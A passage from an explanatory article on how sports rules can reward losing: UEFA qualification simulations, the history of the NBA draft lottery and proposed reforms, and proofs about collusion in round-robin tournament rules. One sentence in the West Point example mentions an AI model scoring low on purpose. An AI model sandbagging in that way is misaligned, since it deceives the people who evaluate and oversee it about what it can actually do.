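where the extra 100 represents home advantage. Hungary's rating was 1745 and Albania's was 1556, so Hungary's win expectancy at home was about 0.84. A formula that fits almost 30,000 international matches turns this figure into an average number of goals for each side, and the simulation then draws the actual scores at random.

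After each run, Csató looked for a team that had just missed a play-off place through the Nations League and was in the same group as a higher team from that list. The simulation then added 100 goals for the higher team in both matches between the two. If this moved the higher team into the top two and gave the other team a play-off place, the run counted as an opportunity to tank.

In about 1.4% of the runs, a team had an opportunity to gain by losing. In 0.8% of the runs, that team was Slovenia, in its match against Hungary. The draw put the two in the same group only about a tenth of the time, so the risk was about 8% when it did. Csató then barred 14 pairs of teams from being in the same group, which reduced the share of runs with such an opportunity to less than 0.013%. UEFA already keeps some teams apart for political and other reasons, so this would have been a small change.

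The 1.4% measures how often a team would have benefited from losing, given all the other results. A real team has to decide during the competition, so the figure is not the probability that a team would try to lose. The simulation still shows which matches are most at risk and how much a repair would help.

### Do hypothetical cases matter?

*A paradox of tournament seeding* (Csató, 2022) concedes that most examples in this literature are hypothetical. If opportunities to gain by losing were common, organisers would probably have changed the rules long ago. There is also no clear evidence that any team has used the loopholes described in this section, so these cases are better evidence about rules than about how teams behave.

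Some of these situations have occurred in practice, though. According to Csató and Ilyin, the Dutch club Heerenveen was better off losing than drawing its match against Feyenoord in May 2012. The Nations League route also nearly caused a problem in November 2025. FourFourTwo's *San Marino can qualify for the World Cup* explains that San Marino, the lowest-ranked team in the world, had won its Nations League group and could reach the play-offs if teams above it on the list finished in the top two of their qualifying groups. One of these teams was Romania, San Marino's last opponent. Koha pointed out that if Romania was still in the race for second place, San Marino would do best to lose by as many goals as possible.

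Romania lost to Bosnia and Herzegovina three days before that match and could no longer finish second, which removed San Marino's incentive to lose. San Marino had lost all seven of its earlier qualifying matches and would probably have lost this one even if it had tried to win.

A faulty rule can also do harm when every team plays honestly. If Lokomotiv had beaten Spartak in the situation that Dagaev and Sonin describe, the win would have kept it out of European competition. Csató argues that such results could damage a sport if fans and clubs noticed them. Repairs such as counting every match or keeping a few teams apart are minor by comparison.

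It is also not very reassuring that nobody has caught a team using one of these loopholes. Romania beat San Marino 7–1, and two of the goals were San Marino own goals (Romania Insider, *Romania ends World Cup qualifiers with 7–1 win against San Marino*). There was no incentive left by then, so there was no reason to suspect that the own goals were deliberate. If Romania had beaten Bosnia and Herzegovina, the same own goals would have looked very suspicious, but it would have been hard to prove whether they were intentional.

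## The NBA draft: helping the weakest without paying for losses

UEFA's qualification rules rewarded losing only by accident, after an unusual run of results. North American leagues deliberately reward poor records through the draft, so in most seasons some teams reach a point where losing helps them more than winning.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) has 30 teams in two conferences of 15. Each team plays 82 regular-season games, and eight teams from each conference reach the playoffs, a knockout tournament for the title. The draft matters a great deal in basketball because a team has only five players on court, so one star makes a big difference. Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?* notes that a future star can make a struggling team dominant for a decade. According to Defector's *The NBA's Lottery Reform Proposal Will Change, But Not Eliminate,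 Tanking*, the draft is the only reliable way to get one, especially for teams that established players don't want to join. If the strongest teams also had first choice of the newcomers, weak teams might stay weak for a long time.

### From a coin flip to a weighted lottery

Before 1985, the NBA flipped a coin between the last-placed teams in the two conferences to decide which would choose first. Critics accused teams of losing on purpose to get into the coin flip. From 1985 to 1989, the league held a lottery that gave every team that missed the playoffs an equal chance of the first pick. Further defeats no longer helped a team that was already out of playoff contention, but the worst team had no better chance than one that had narrowly missed the playoffs. In 1990 the league began to weight the lottery towards the worst teams, and it has changed the weights several times since. The table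 gives the chance of the first pick by final position, mostly from figures that Banchio and Munro collected.

| Draft | Worst team | Second-worst | Third-worst | Fourth-worst | Tenth-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | – |
| 1990–1993 | 16.7% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| 1994 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| 2010–2018 | 25.0% | 19.9% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 1.1% |
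| 2019–2026 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| From 2027 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Under the 2010–2018 odds, a team that dropped from second-worst to worst raised its chance of the first pick by 5.1 percentage points. The 2019 odds removed that gain, but the worst team still had a better guaranteed pick. The lottery decided only the first four picks, and the other teams chose in order of their records, starting with the worst. The worst team could therefore fall no lower than fifth, while the second-worst could fall to sixth.

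### Evidence that teams lose on purpose

A long run of defeats doesn't prove that a team is tanking. A team with nothing left to play for may rest injured players or give young ones experience, and a bad team will lose often anyway. Because the draft rules have changed over time, researchers can compare seasons in which losing improved a team's draft prospects with seasons in which it did not. Banchio and Munro cite Taylor and Trogdon (2002), who documented deliberate losing in the NBA, and Fornwagner (2019), who documented it in the National Hockey League.

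The 2025–26 NBA season provided more direct evidence. The next draft class looked very strong, and five teams (Washington, Utah, Indiana, Memphis and Brooklyn) won fewer than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February. No earlier season had so many teams losing that often after the break, according to WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery*. Defector argues that the ten worst teams were all trying to lose, and describes invented injuries and good players leaving close games.

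The league fined Utah $500,000 for keeping two of its best players out of the fourth quarter in two games, one of which Utah won. It also fined Indiana $100,000, as theScore reported. Utah had more at stake than its lottery odds. Teams often trade away a future pick with a protection, which means they keep it if it turns out to be high. Utah would keep its 2026 pick only if it was in the top eight, so it could have lost the pick altogether by winning too many games. Utah got the second pick, and Washington won the lottery.

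The badminton players in London were themselves trying to lose. In the NBA, a manager or coach can make defeat likely by choosing who plays, even if the players on court do their best. A rule requiring best effort, like the one in badminton's code, would not prohibit this unless it also covered team selection.

Tanking also makes a poor record less useful as evidence of who needs help. Banchio and Munro give an example from West Point, the US military academy, where the lowest-ranked graduate traditionally received a cash prize. According to a 1973 graduate, candidates for the prize had to know the material perfectly to miss enough questions to rank last without failing. An AI model that scores low on purpose would need a similar skill.

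### Why changing the odds did not solve the problem

A team in the NBA is competing for two prizes, and winning helps with one of them and losing with the other. Let $P$ be the value of reaching the playoffs and $D$ the value of the first pick. Let $q$ be a team's chance of reaching the playoffs and $y$ its chance of getting the first pick, with $W$ and $L$ standing for a win or a loss in the next game. Banchio and Munro's condition for trying to win is

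$$(q_W - q_L)\,P \;\geq\; (y_L - y_W)\,D.$$

The left-hand side is the value a win adds through the playoffs, and the right-hand side is the value a loss adds through the draft. This is the original inequality, $V(\text{win} \mid h) \geq V(\text{loss} \mid h)$, with the playoff and draft prizes written separately.

Suppose the playoffs are worth ten times as much as the first pick, as Banchio and Munro assume in their calculations. Early in the season, a win might raise a team's chance of reaching the playoffs by two percentage points, which is worth $0.2D$. A loss might raise its chance of the first pick by one point, which is worth $0.01D$, so the team should try to win. By March the same team may have no chance of reaching the playoffs. The left-hand side is then zero, so even a tiny gain in the draft is a reason to lose.

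Banchio and Munro prove that no set of odds can avoid this while favouring the weakest. Suppose a draft rule has these properties:

1. A team's chance of the pick depends only on its final ranking.
2. Among teams outside the playoffs, a lower-placed team never has a smaller chance than a higher-placed one.
3. The condition above holds for every team after every possible run of results.

The theorem is that the rule must then give every team outside the playoffs the same chance.

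To prove this, let $p_k$ be the chance that the team finishing in place $k$ gets the pick. Suppose the rule gives some teams outside the playoffs different chances. Then there are two neighbouring places, $m$ and $m+1$, with $p_{m+1} > p_m$. Consider a team that is already out of the running for the playoffs and whose last game decides only whether it finishes in place $m$ or $m+1$. The game cannot affect its chance of reaching the playoffs, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero, while the right-hand side, $(p_{m+1} - p_m)D$, is positive. The condition fails, which contradicts the third property, so all the chances must be equal.

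The proof works only if such a season is possible. Banchio and Munro assume this in a more general form that also covers games before the last day. The assumption is easy to accept for a league with 82 games per team.

An equal lottery satisfies the condition if teams value the playoffs enough. With 14 teams in the lottery, missing the playoffs is worth $D/14$, so a team should still prefer to qualify if $P > D/14$.

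The theorem explains why the NBA kept changing the odds without finding a set that satisfied everyone, because steeper odds help the weakest teams more but also give them more reason to lose. But the theorem doesn't show that every unequal lottery will cause much tanking. Banchio and Munro largely leave out the immediate benefits of a win, such as happier fans. If a win has even a small value of its own, the odds can differ slightly between neighbouring places without making losing worthwhile.

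### Freezing the odds during the season

The theorem covers only rules that depend on the final ranking, so a rule that also uses the order of the results might do better. Banchio and Munro designed one that works as follows:

1. Before the season, every team's chance of the first pick equals its probability of finishing last. If the teams are equally strong, each of the 30 starts with a chance of 1/30.
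2. After every game, the league recalculates these probabilities from the results so far.
3. The first time that any team would gain by losing its next game, the league freezes the odds for every team.

Before the freeze, every team has a reason to win, because the odds freeze as soon as any team lacks one. After the freeze, a loss can no longer improve a team's chance of the pick, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero.

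This is hard to test on past seasons, because teams might have played differently under another rule. Banchio and Munro therefore used the seasons from 1985 to 1989, when the equal lottery gave teams no reason to lose. They treated every remaining game as a coin toss to estimate each team's chances, and assumed that the playoffs were worth ten times as much as the first pick. On average, the team that eventually finished last had a 38.6% chance of the first pick, against 14% under the equal lottery until 1988 and 11% in 1989, when the league had more teams. The odds froze about 45% of the way through the season.

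In 1987 the odds froze after 371 games. The Los Angeles Clippers had just begun a long losing run, and they finished last with 12 wins. Their chance of the pick was 59%, but the rule was less accurate for the other weak teams. San Antonio finished with 28 wins and had a 17.4% chance, while New Jersey finished with 24 wins and had a 5.1% chance. San Antonio's chance was higher because it was doing badly when the odds froze. Teams that later reached the playoffs had a combined chance of 3%.

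The best possible version of this idea would adjust the odds with all future incentives in mind, but computing it would require considering every possible course of a 1,230-game season. Banchio and Munro could do this only for a toy tournament with three players and six rounds. They measured how far the odds were from giving the prize to the last-placed player with certainty, so zero is a perfect score. When the main prize was worth much more than the aid, their simple rule scored about 0.067 and the best possible rule about 0.038. The simple rule does worse partly because it freezes everyone's odds as soon as one player has a reason to lose.

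Freezing has a more serious problem if some teams know from the start that they are weak. Suppose winning the first game raises a bad team's chance of reaching the playoffs by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $0.01D$ if the playoffs are worth ten times the pick. Suppose losing raises its chance of finishing last by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $0.015D$. Losing is then worth more than winning, so the odds must freeze before anyone has played. Banchio and Munro made this much less likely in their test by treating every game as a coin toss.

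In *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*, Highley, Duncan and Volkov (2026) think this would happen in most seasons. They also object that the league would need to know how much each team privately values the playoffs and the pick, and that few fans could follow the calculation. A fixed date would be simpler, but teams would have a reason to tank before it. Munro told *Scientific American* that NBA officials worried an early cutoff might lead teams to start losing on the first day.

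### The 3-2-1 lottery

On 28 May 2026, the NBA's team owners voted 29 to 1 for a different solution, a new lottery that begins with the 2027 draft. It includes 16 teams, each with one, two or three balls in the draw.

The number of balls depends partly on the play-in tournament, a short knockout for the last two playoff places in each conference. The top six teams qualify directly. The seventh-placed team plays the eighth, and the winner qualifies. The ninth plays the tenth, and the winner plays the loser of the first game for the remaining place. The last column of the table assumes both teams have an even chance in every play-in game.

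| Regular-season finish | Balls per team | Chance of first pick | Chance of reaching the playoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th or 8th in the conference | 1 for the loser of their game, none for the winner | 2.7% or 0 | 75% |
| 9th or 10th in the conference | 2 | 5.4% | 25% |
| Below 10th, but not among the league's three worst | 3 | 8.1% | 0 |
| Among the league's three worst | 2 | 5.4% | 0 |

Across both conferences, the two losers have one ball each, the four teams in ninth and tenth have two, the next seven have three and the three worst have two. That makes 2 + 8 + 21 + 6 = 37 balls. A team with three balls has a 3/37, or 8.1%, chance of the first pick.

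A win can now help a very bad team in the draft. If the third-worst team overtakes the fourth-worst, it gains a lottery ball and its chance of the first pick rises from 5.4% to 8.1%. Between fourth-worst and tenth-worst, moving up or down doesn't change the odds. So once a team can no longer reach the play-in, winning never reduces its chance of the first pick.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new lottery lacks the second property. It gives the three worst teams a smaller chance at the first pick than the seven above them. Each of the three also has less than the 6.25% chance it would have in an equal lottery among 16 teams. In return, they can fall no lower than 12th in the draft, while other lottery teams can fall to 16th. Justin Olmanson, who has proposed a lottery with three tiers of weak teams, told Scientific American that the new system will ensure the bottom three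 really are the weakest. The league will therefore identify the weakest teams more accurately, but will use that information to reduce the help they get.

The reason to lose is now around the play-in. The 11th-placed team in a conference usually has three balls, and the 10th has two. Finishing 10th gives a team a 25% chance of reaching the playoffs but costs it a 2.7% chance of the first pick, so it should want to finish 10th if

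$$0.25\,P \;\geq\; 0.027\,D.$$

This is true whenever the playoffs are worth more than about a ninth of the first pick's value. Banchio and Munro assume they are worth ten times as much as the pick, in which case no team would come close to dropping out on purpose. But a team that expects to lose in the first round may value the playoffs much less, especially if the draft includes a future star. If it has only a 10% chance of getting through the play-in, it should drop out unless the playoffs are worth more than about 27% of the pick's value.

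The calculation also leaves out the other picks, so it understates the benefit of dropping out. The league will now draw all 16 lottery picks, not just the first four. By a rough calculation, a third ball raises a team's chance of a top-four pick from about 22% to about 32%.

The incentive to lose the game between seventh and eighth is probably not as strong as Defector expects. The winner is sure of a playoff place, while the loser gets a lottery ball and still has an even chance of qualifying. A team that loses therefore gives up a 50% chance of a playoff place for a 2.7% chance of the first pick, which is worthwhile only if it values a playoff place at less than about a nineteenth of that pick. The loser keeps its ball whatever happens in the next game, so it has no reason to lose that one too.

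Dallas set a precedent for dropping out in 2022–23, when it tanked out of the play-in places to keep its draft pick. It used the pick on Dereck Lively II and reached the NBA Finals the next season. This is only one case, although Defector treats it as proof that tanking works. Dallas also stood to lose its pick, a much bigger loss than one lottery ball. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects teams to make similar choices under the new rules, although traded picks and other restrictions will affect which teams benefit.

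Some of these restrictions apply to teams that have recently had high picks. According to Hoops Rumors, a basketball news site, no team can win the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row. The limit applies even if the team has traded the pick. Utah chose fifth in 2025 and second in 2026, so its 2027 pick cannot be in the top five. Memphis may receive that pick through a trade, which probably explains why it cast the only vote against the reform.

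The league also banned teams from protecting traded picks in positions 12 to 15, but other protections remain. It gave itself more power to punish tanking. It can reduce a team's lottery odds, move its pick or impose fines, reportedly of up to $10 million. Highley and colleagues doubt that punishment can work, because a league cannot reliably prove intent and may punish teams that are simply weak. The new system will expire after the 2029 draft unless the owners renew it.

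Early evidence from the 2026–27 season is mixed. Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, thinks more teams are trying to win than in recent years. But on 7 December, about a quarter of the way through the season, Ziller (2026) reported in *The Zone of Shame consumes all* that seven teams were on pace for 25 wins or fewer. Seven teams were also on that pace at the same stage a year earlier, and five teams were in both groups.

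These observations are compatible, because a team can try harder and still be bad. Some of the seven also have little reason to care about the new penalty. New Orleans, for example, keeps its pick only if it lands in the top four, and might prefer to give it up this year if it thinks the draft class is weak. The better test will come in the spring, when teams near tenth place decide whether to keep trying.

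### Rewarding wins after elimination

The Gold Plan, which Adam Gold proposed in 2010, gives teams a reason to win after they are eliminated from playoff contention. It ranks them by how many games they win after elimination, and the team with the most wins gets the first draft pick. Weak teams are eliminated earlier, so they have more games in which to collect wins. The Professional Women's Hockey League uses this system.

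But before that point, a team that expects to miss the playoffs can gain by losing, because its wins then start counting sooner. Banchio and Munro therefore classify the plan as not fully incentive compatible. The plan also does little to help a team too weak to win many games even when it tries.

*Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (Benesh, 2026) proposes a version in which teams don't know when their wins begin to count. After the season, the league looks at how many games the sixth-placed team in the conference lost. If it lost 33, each team's wins count after its 34th loss, because by then it could not have done better than the sixth-placed team.

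Portland won 21 games and lost 61 in 2023–24. Under the original Gold Plan, its wins would have begun to count on 11 March, when it had lost 46 games and Phoenix had won 38. Portland won three games after that. New Orleans finished sixth with 33 defeats, so under Benesh's version Portland's wins would have counted from 2 February, when it lost its 34th game. It won six games after that.

Portland could not have known this date in February. If New Orleans had won its last game of the season, on 14 April, the date would have been 28 January. As things turned out, a Portland team trying to improve its draft position should have lost its game on 29 January. If New Orleans had won in April, Portland should have tried to win that January game.

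The uncertainty is limited, though. In full 82-game seasons since 2000, the sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games. Even with a hidden date, a tanking team can safely lose its first 28 games. After about 42 losses, it should always try to win. Benesh argues that few teams would want to lose more than half their games, which would be a big improvement on 2025–26 but still allow a lot of deliberate losing.

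Benesh acknowledges that the worst teams would find it harder to get a high pick. A strong team with several injured players early in the season could benefit, because it might lose enough games to start the count and then win many games after the players returned.

### Lottery tickets that carry over

Another way to avoid the theorem is to judge teams over several seasons. Banchio and Munro mention that Stanford's business school now bases financial aid on three years of a student's income and assets, which reduces the reward for looking poor just before applying.

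The WNBA, the women's basketball league, bases its draft lottery odds on two seasons of results. Scientific American describes this as a way to reduce the reward for tanking, but Highley and colleagues think it makes the problem worse. Each loss counts for less in any one draft but affects two drafts. Even a team that reaches the playoffs this year has a reason to lose, because a worse record may improve its lottery odds next year.

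Highley and colleagues avoid this with their Carry-Over Lottery Allocation (COLA), which gives every team that misses the playoffs 1,000 new lottery tickets, regardless of how many games it won. The lottery decides the first four picks, and tickets that don't win carry over to later years.

Teams give up lottery tickets when they do well in the playoffs or win one of the top four picks. The champion and the team that wins the first pick give up all of theirs. The losing finalist and the team with the second pick give up 75%, the losers of the conference finals and the team with the third pick give up 50%, and the teams that lose in the second round and the team with the fourth pick give up 25%. A team that loses in the first round keeps its tickets but can't use them that year.

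Once a team is out of contention, it gets no extra tickets for losing more games. But the system is incentive compatible only under five assumptions, and Highley and colleagues consider when each might fail.

| Assumption | When it could fail | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the regular season, teams care most about reaching the playoffs, then about the lottery, then about winning for its own sake | Years with exceptional new players | Let some playoff teams into the lottery |
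| In the playoffs, teams care most about advancing | The same years | The same |
| Picks 5 to 14 are worth about the same | If teams start losing to move up among them | Draw those picks too |
| Teams do not try to influence which other teams enter the lottery | If the other teams have very different numbers of tickets | Let first-round losers into the lottery |
| No team has traded away a pick with a protection | Already false | Allow protections only for picks 1 to 4 |

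The fourth assumption seems fairly safe. A team already eliminated from the playoffs could help an opponent with many tickets qualify by losing to it, so that a team with fewer tickets enters the lottery instead. In a simulation of 1,000 seasons, the team with the most to gain would typically have raised its chance of the first pick from 13.9% to 14.5% this way. The largest possible gain in any season was three percentage points.

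The first assumption is harder to defend. Like an equal lottery, COLA gives a team a chance at the first pick for missing the playoffs, and that chance can be large for a team with many saved tickets. Highley and colleagues accept that no rule can both help weak teams and prevent tanking if every team prefers the lottery to the playoffs.

They propose asking journalists and analysts before each season how many playoff teams the lottery must include to prevent tanking. If 30% say it should include teams that lose in the first round, 40% say teams that lose in the first two rounds, and 30% want no change, then 70% want to include at least the first-round losers. The league therefore adds those teams but not the second-round losers, because only 40% wanted to include them.

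The respondents also predict one another's answers, and the league pays them more for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than others predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly, even though nobody can check their answers. But the scheme is hard to explain to fans, which was also one of Highley and colleagues' objections to Banchio and Munro's rule. Letting playoff teams into the lottery also leaves less help for weak teams.

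In 50 simulations of 100 seasons each, no team missed the playoffs more than ten years in a row. This suggests that COLA would not trap teams at the bottom, but the simulations assume that all teams are equally well run and leave out years when the lottery admits playoff teams.

The table compares the systems by applying them to the 2024–25 season. The last column gives each team's position in Benesh's ranking of the 14 teams that missed the playoffs, and the other columns give its chance of getting the first pick.

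| Team | Wins–losses | Actual lottery | 3-2-1 | COLA | Benesh's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 17–65 | 14.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 7th |
| Washington | 18–64 | 14.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 2nd |
| Philadelphia | 24–58 | 10.5% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 14th |
| Toronto | 30–52 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 1st |
| Chicago | 39–43 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 3rd |
| Sacramento | 40–42 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 12th |

Under COLA, Sacramento has the best chance despite winning almost half its games, because it had won no playoff series since 2005 and had seldom been lucky in the lottery. Philadelphia has little chance because it had reached the playoffs in each of the previous seven seasons. COLA therefore helps teams that have long been unsuccessful, but a team that suddenly collapses may have to wait years for a good pick.

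Benesh's ranking favours teams that kept winning late in the season. Toronto moves from seventh-worst to first, while Philadelphia, which many people accused of tanking, drops to the bottom. But all these teams played under rules that rewarded losing. Philadelphia might have won more games under another system, so the table cannot show which teams were the weakest.

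## Choosing one winner from head-to-head results: what can be proved

A draft lottery is meant to identify the weakest team and reward it. A contest to name a champion gives no prize for finishing last, but theorists have proved that no reasonable way of choosing the winner removes every incentive to fix a match.

Their model is a round-robin of $n$ teams with no draws. The organiser looks at all the results and names one champion, perhaps by lottery. A rule therefore turns a full set of results into a chance of the title for each team. Schvartzman's *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?* (2024) lists three properties that a good rule should have:

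1. A Condorcet winner, which has beaten every other team, is certain to become champion.
2. No team can improve its own chance by losing a match, so the rule is incentive compatible.
3. No group of teams can improve its combined chance by fixing the matches among its members.

A group's combined chance is the probability that one of its members becomes champion. Teams that will share the prize money care about this probability, as does a company that owns two teams in the same e-sports tournament. The model leaves out betting, which gives players a reason to fix matches under any format.

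A rule can easily have the second and third properties without the first. For example, the organiser could draw one match at random and make its winner the champion. Two teams that fixed their match would change only which of them became champion if it was drawn. But in a league of 20, a team that won all its matches would have only a 10% chance of the title.

It's also easy to have the first two without the third. The organiser could give the title to a Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise draw lots among all the teams. If every team in a league of 20 has lost at least once, any two teams have a combined 10% chance of winning the title. But if one of them has lost only to the other, they can raise that to 100% by reversing the result of their match.

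### The three-team cycle

The first and third properties conflict in a league of just three teams. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No team is unbeaten, so the rule may divide the title chances in any way. Call these chances $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, which add up to 1.

Any two of these teams can make one of them a Condorcet winner. For example, if A deliberately loses to B, then B has beaten both other teams and must become champion. A and B's combined chance of winning rises from $r_A + r_B$ to 1, so they gain $r_C$, the chance that C had before.

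| Colluding pair | Fixed result | Champion | Pair's gain | Chance the loser gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A loses to B | B | $r_C$ | $r_A$ |
| B and C | B loses to C | C | $r_A$ | $r_B$ |
| C and A | C loses to A | A | $r_B$ | $r_C$ |

The three gains add up to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. The same argument works in a larger league if every other team loses to A, B and C. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) gave this proof in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*. Altman and Kleinberg had already shown in 2010 that the two properties were incompatible, but not how large the gain had to be.

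An organiser could give up either property. Altman and Kleinberg considered rules that sometimes deny the title to an unbeaten team, which might be acceptable in an election where nobody looks at every head-to-head comparison. Schneider and colleagues thought no sport could accept such a rule, and looked for the one that leaves colluding teams the least to gain. Fines, bans or embarrassment can more easily outweigh a smaller gain.

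### Why a random knockout does as well as possible

A knockout with a random draw is the best possible rule for pairs. We can see why by adding a team D, which loses to everyone, to the three-team cycle. The semi-finals then have three equally likely draws. The table shows what happens if A loses to B on purpose whenever they meet.

| Semi-finals | Champion if all play honestly | Champion if A loses to B |
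|---|---|---|
| A v B, C v D | C | B |
| A v C, B v D | B | B |
| A v D, B v C | A | B |

The fix helps the pair only in the first draw. In the second, C knocks A out before A can meet B. In the third, A would have won the final anyway, so the fix only moves the title from A to B. The pair's combined chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 1, a gain of exactly 1/3.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose A and B fix a match that A would have won, and the fix helps them in some draw. Without the fix, A would have lost to a later opponent, C. Swapping B's part of the draw with C's makes A meet C first, so the fixed match never takes place. If we instead swap A's part with C's, then if A gets as far as B, it can beat everyone after that, so the pair would have won the title without the fix. With some further swaps to avoid counting any draw twice, each draw in which the fix helps can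 be matched with two of its own in which it doesn't, so the fix helps in at most a third of all draws.

This calculation assumes that the teams agree on the fix before they know the draw. After seeing the draw, the pair in the example may know that a fix will raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the draw as late as possible, though they recognise that this inconveniences athletes and fans and may reduce ticket sales. They think that even under the best rule, the punishment for fixing an Olympic match might have to be roughly as severe as losing a gold medal.

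The most common way to decide a round-robin, giving the title to the team with the most wins, can let two teams gain almost as much as possible by fixing their match. If nine teams are arranged in a circle and each has beaten the next four, every team has four wins. Whatever the tie-breaker, some pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/9 of winning the title. If the winner of their match had lost it instead, the other team would have five wins and take the title. That raises the pair's combined chance by at least 7/9, and the gain approaches 1 as the number of teams grows.

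The theorem is not a reason to turn every league into a knockout. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that Spain lost its first match at the 2010 World Cup but won the tournament. A knockout would have eliminated Spain after that match. The theorem also measures only the largest possible gain, which may come from a set of results that rarely occurs.

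Real teams are also less certain about future results than the teams in the proof. In *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021), Ding and Weinberg assume that no team has more than a $1/2 + \varepsilon$ chance of winning any match and that the results are independent. The best possible rule then limits a pair's gain to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3} + \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

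| Strongest possible favourite | Largest gain for a pair |
|---|---|
| 50% (every match is a coin toss) | 0 |
| 60% | 4 percentage points |
| 80% | 16 percentage points |
| 100% (every result is known) | 33 percentage points |

A random knockout achieves this limit for every value of $\varepsilon$, so close competition reduces the incentive to collude.

### Randomized Death Match and larger groups

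Ding and Weinberg also introduced Randomized Death Match, a rule with the same guarantee. The organiser repeatedly picks two teams at random and eliminates the loser of their match, until one team is left.

No sport is likely to adopt Randomized Death Match, but theorists like it because they can analyse it one elimination at a time. After each elimination, the rule starts again with one team fewer. Dinev and Weinberg (2023) used this in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* to prove that the most three colluding teams can gain is 31/60, or about 52 percentage points.

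Their worst case has five teams. U, V and W collude, and A and B do not.

| Team | Beats |
|---|---|
| A | B, U, V |
| B | U, V |
| U | V, W |
| V | W |
| W | A, B |

V lost three of the ten matches, so it has a 3/10 chance of being the first team out. The other chances are calculated the same way, and the last column comes from repeating the analysis with four teams.

| First team out | Probability | Colluders' combined chance afterwards |
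|---|---|---|
| V | 3/10 | 2/3 |
| U | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| W | 2/10 | 0 |
| B | 2/10 | 1/2 |
| A | 1/10 | 1/2 |

If W is eliminated first, the group has no chance, because A beats everyone who is left. Averaging over the five cases gives the group a 29/60 chance of winning. If U and V both lose to W on purpose, W has beaten everyone and is certain to win, which raises the group's chance by 31/60.

Randomized Death Match also discourages a team from entering copies of itself. Dinev and Weinberg consider a vote between proposals in which somebody submits many near-identical versions of one. Unless the original beats every rival, the chance that any version wins approaches zero as the number of copies grows. This happens because almost every rival soon meets a copy, so the rivals that lose to the copies go out early and only those that beat the copies remain.

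A pair's gain can also be measured as a multiple of its original chance. Moving from 1% to 30% is a smaller gain in percentage points than moving from 67% to 100%, but it makes the pair 30 times as likely to win. Ding, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* that Randomized Death Match never lets a pair multiply its chance by more than 1.5. No rule that always picks an unbeaten team as the winner can do better, because in a three-team cycle some pair starts with a chance of 2/3 or less and can raise it to 1 by changing the result of its own match. A random knockout has no such limit, because it can let a pair with no chance of winning gain one.

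For larger groups, the exact limits are mostly unknown. Schneider and colleagues extended the three-team cycle to a circle of $2k-1$ teams, each of which beats the next $k-1$. In such a circle, $k$ neighbours can make one of their number a Condorcet winner, and some group of this size must gain at least

$$\frac{k-1}{2k-1}.$$

The lower bound on a colluding group's gain is 1/3 for pairs and 2/5 for groups of three, and it approaches 1/2 as groups get larger. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve this bound for every group size, but Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues refuted this. They proved that 939 colluding teams in a league of 1,878 can gain more than 1/2 under any rule that always chooses an unbeaten team as the winner. They concede that nobody should expect 939 teams to conspire. But a computer search of small leagues would not have revealed the problem,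 since their own searches found promising rules for up to seven teams.

| Colluding teams | Gain that some group can always make | Best guarantee so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Any number | More than 1/2 | 2/3, but a team may gain by losing |

*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* proves the guarantee for groups of three. Its rule depends on how close the results are to having a Condorcet winner. If they are far from it, the rule draws lots among all the teams, since no small group could gain much by fixing matches. If they are close, the rule gives most of the chance of winning to the few teams that could gain by fixing matches, which leaves them less to gain.

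The rule in the last row of the table, by Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, limits the gain of every group, whatever its size, to 2/3. But it is not incentive compatible, so an organiser who adopted it would protect the title from large conspiracies, which are rare, but give individual teams a reason to lose.

### Teams that care which of them wins

All these results assume that colluding teams care only about their combined chance of winning. But most teams would much rather win the title themselves. A team that loses on purpose might also find that its partner won't share the prize, be punished by the organiser, or damage its reputation. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, measure how selfish a team is with a number $\lambda$. The team will lose on purpose only if doing so raises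 the pair's combined chance of winning by more than $\lambda$ times the chance the team itself gives up.

At $\lambda = 0$, teams care only about their combined chance of winning, and the earlier results apply. At the other extreme, a team will not give up any of its own chance. Altman and Kleinberg showed that in this case an organiser can prevent collusion between two teams and still always reward an unbeaten team. The remaining question is how selfish teams must be for an organiser to do both.

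The table for the three-team cycle shows that $\lambda$ must be at least 1 to prevent collusion. Its last two columns each add up to 1, so in at least one row the pair's gain is no smaller than the chance the loser gives up, and that pair will collude if $\lambda$ is below 1. If each team has a 1/3 chance of winning and $\lambda$ is exactly 1, a team that loses on purpose gives up 1/3 for a combined gain of 1/3, which is just too little to make losing worthwhile.

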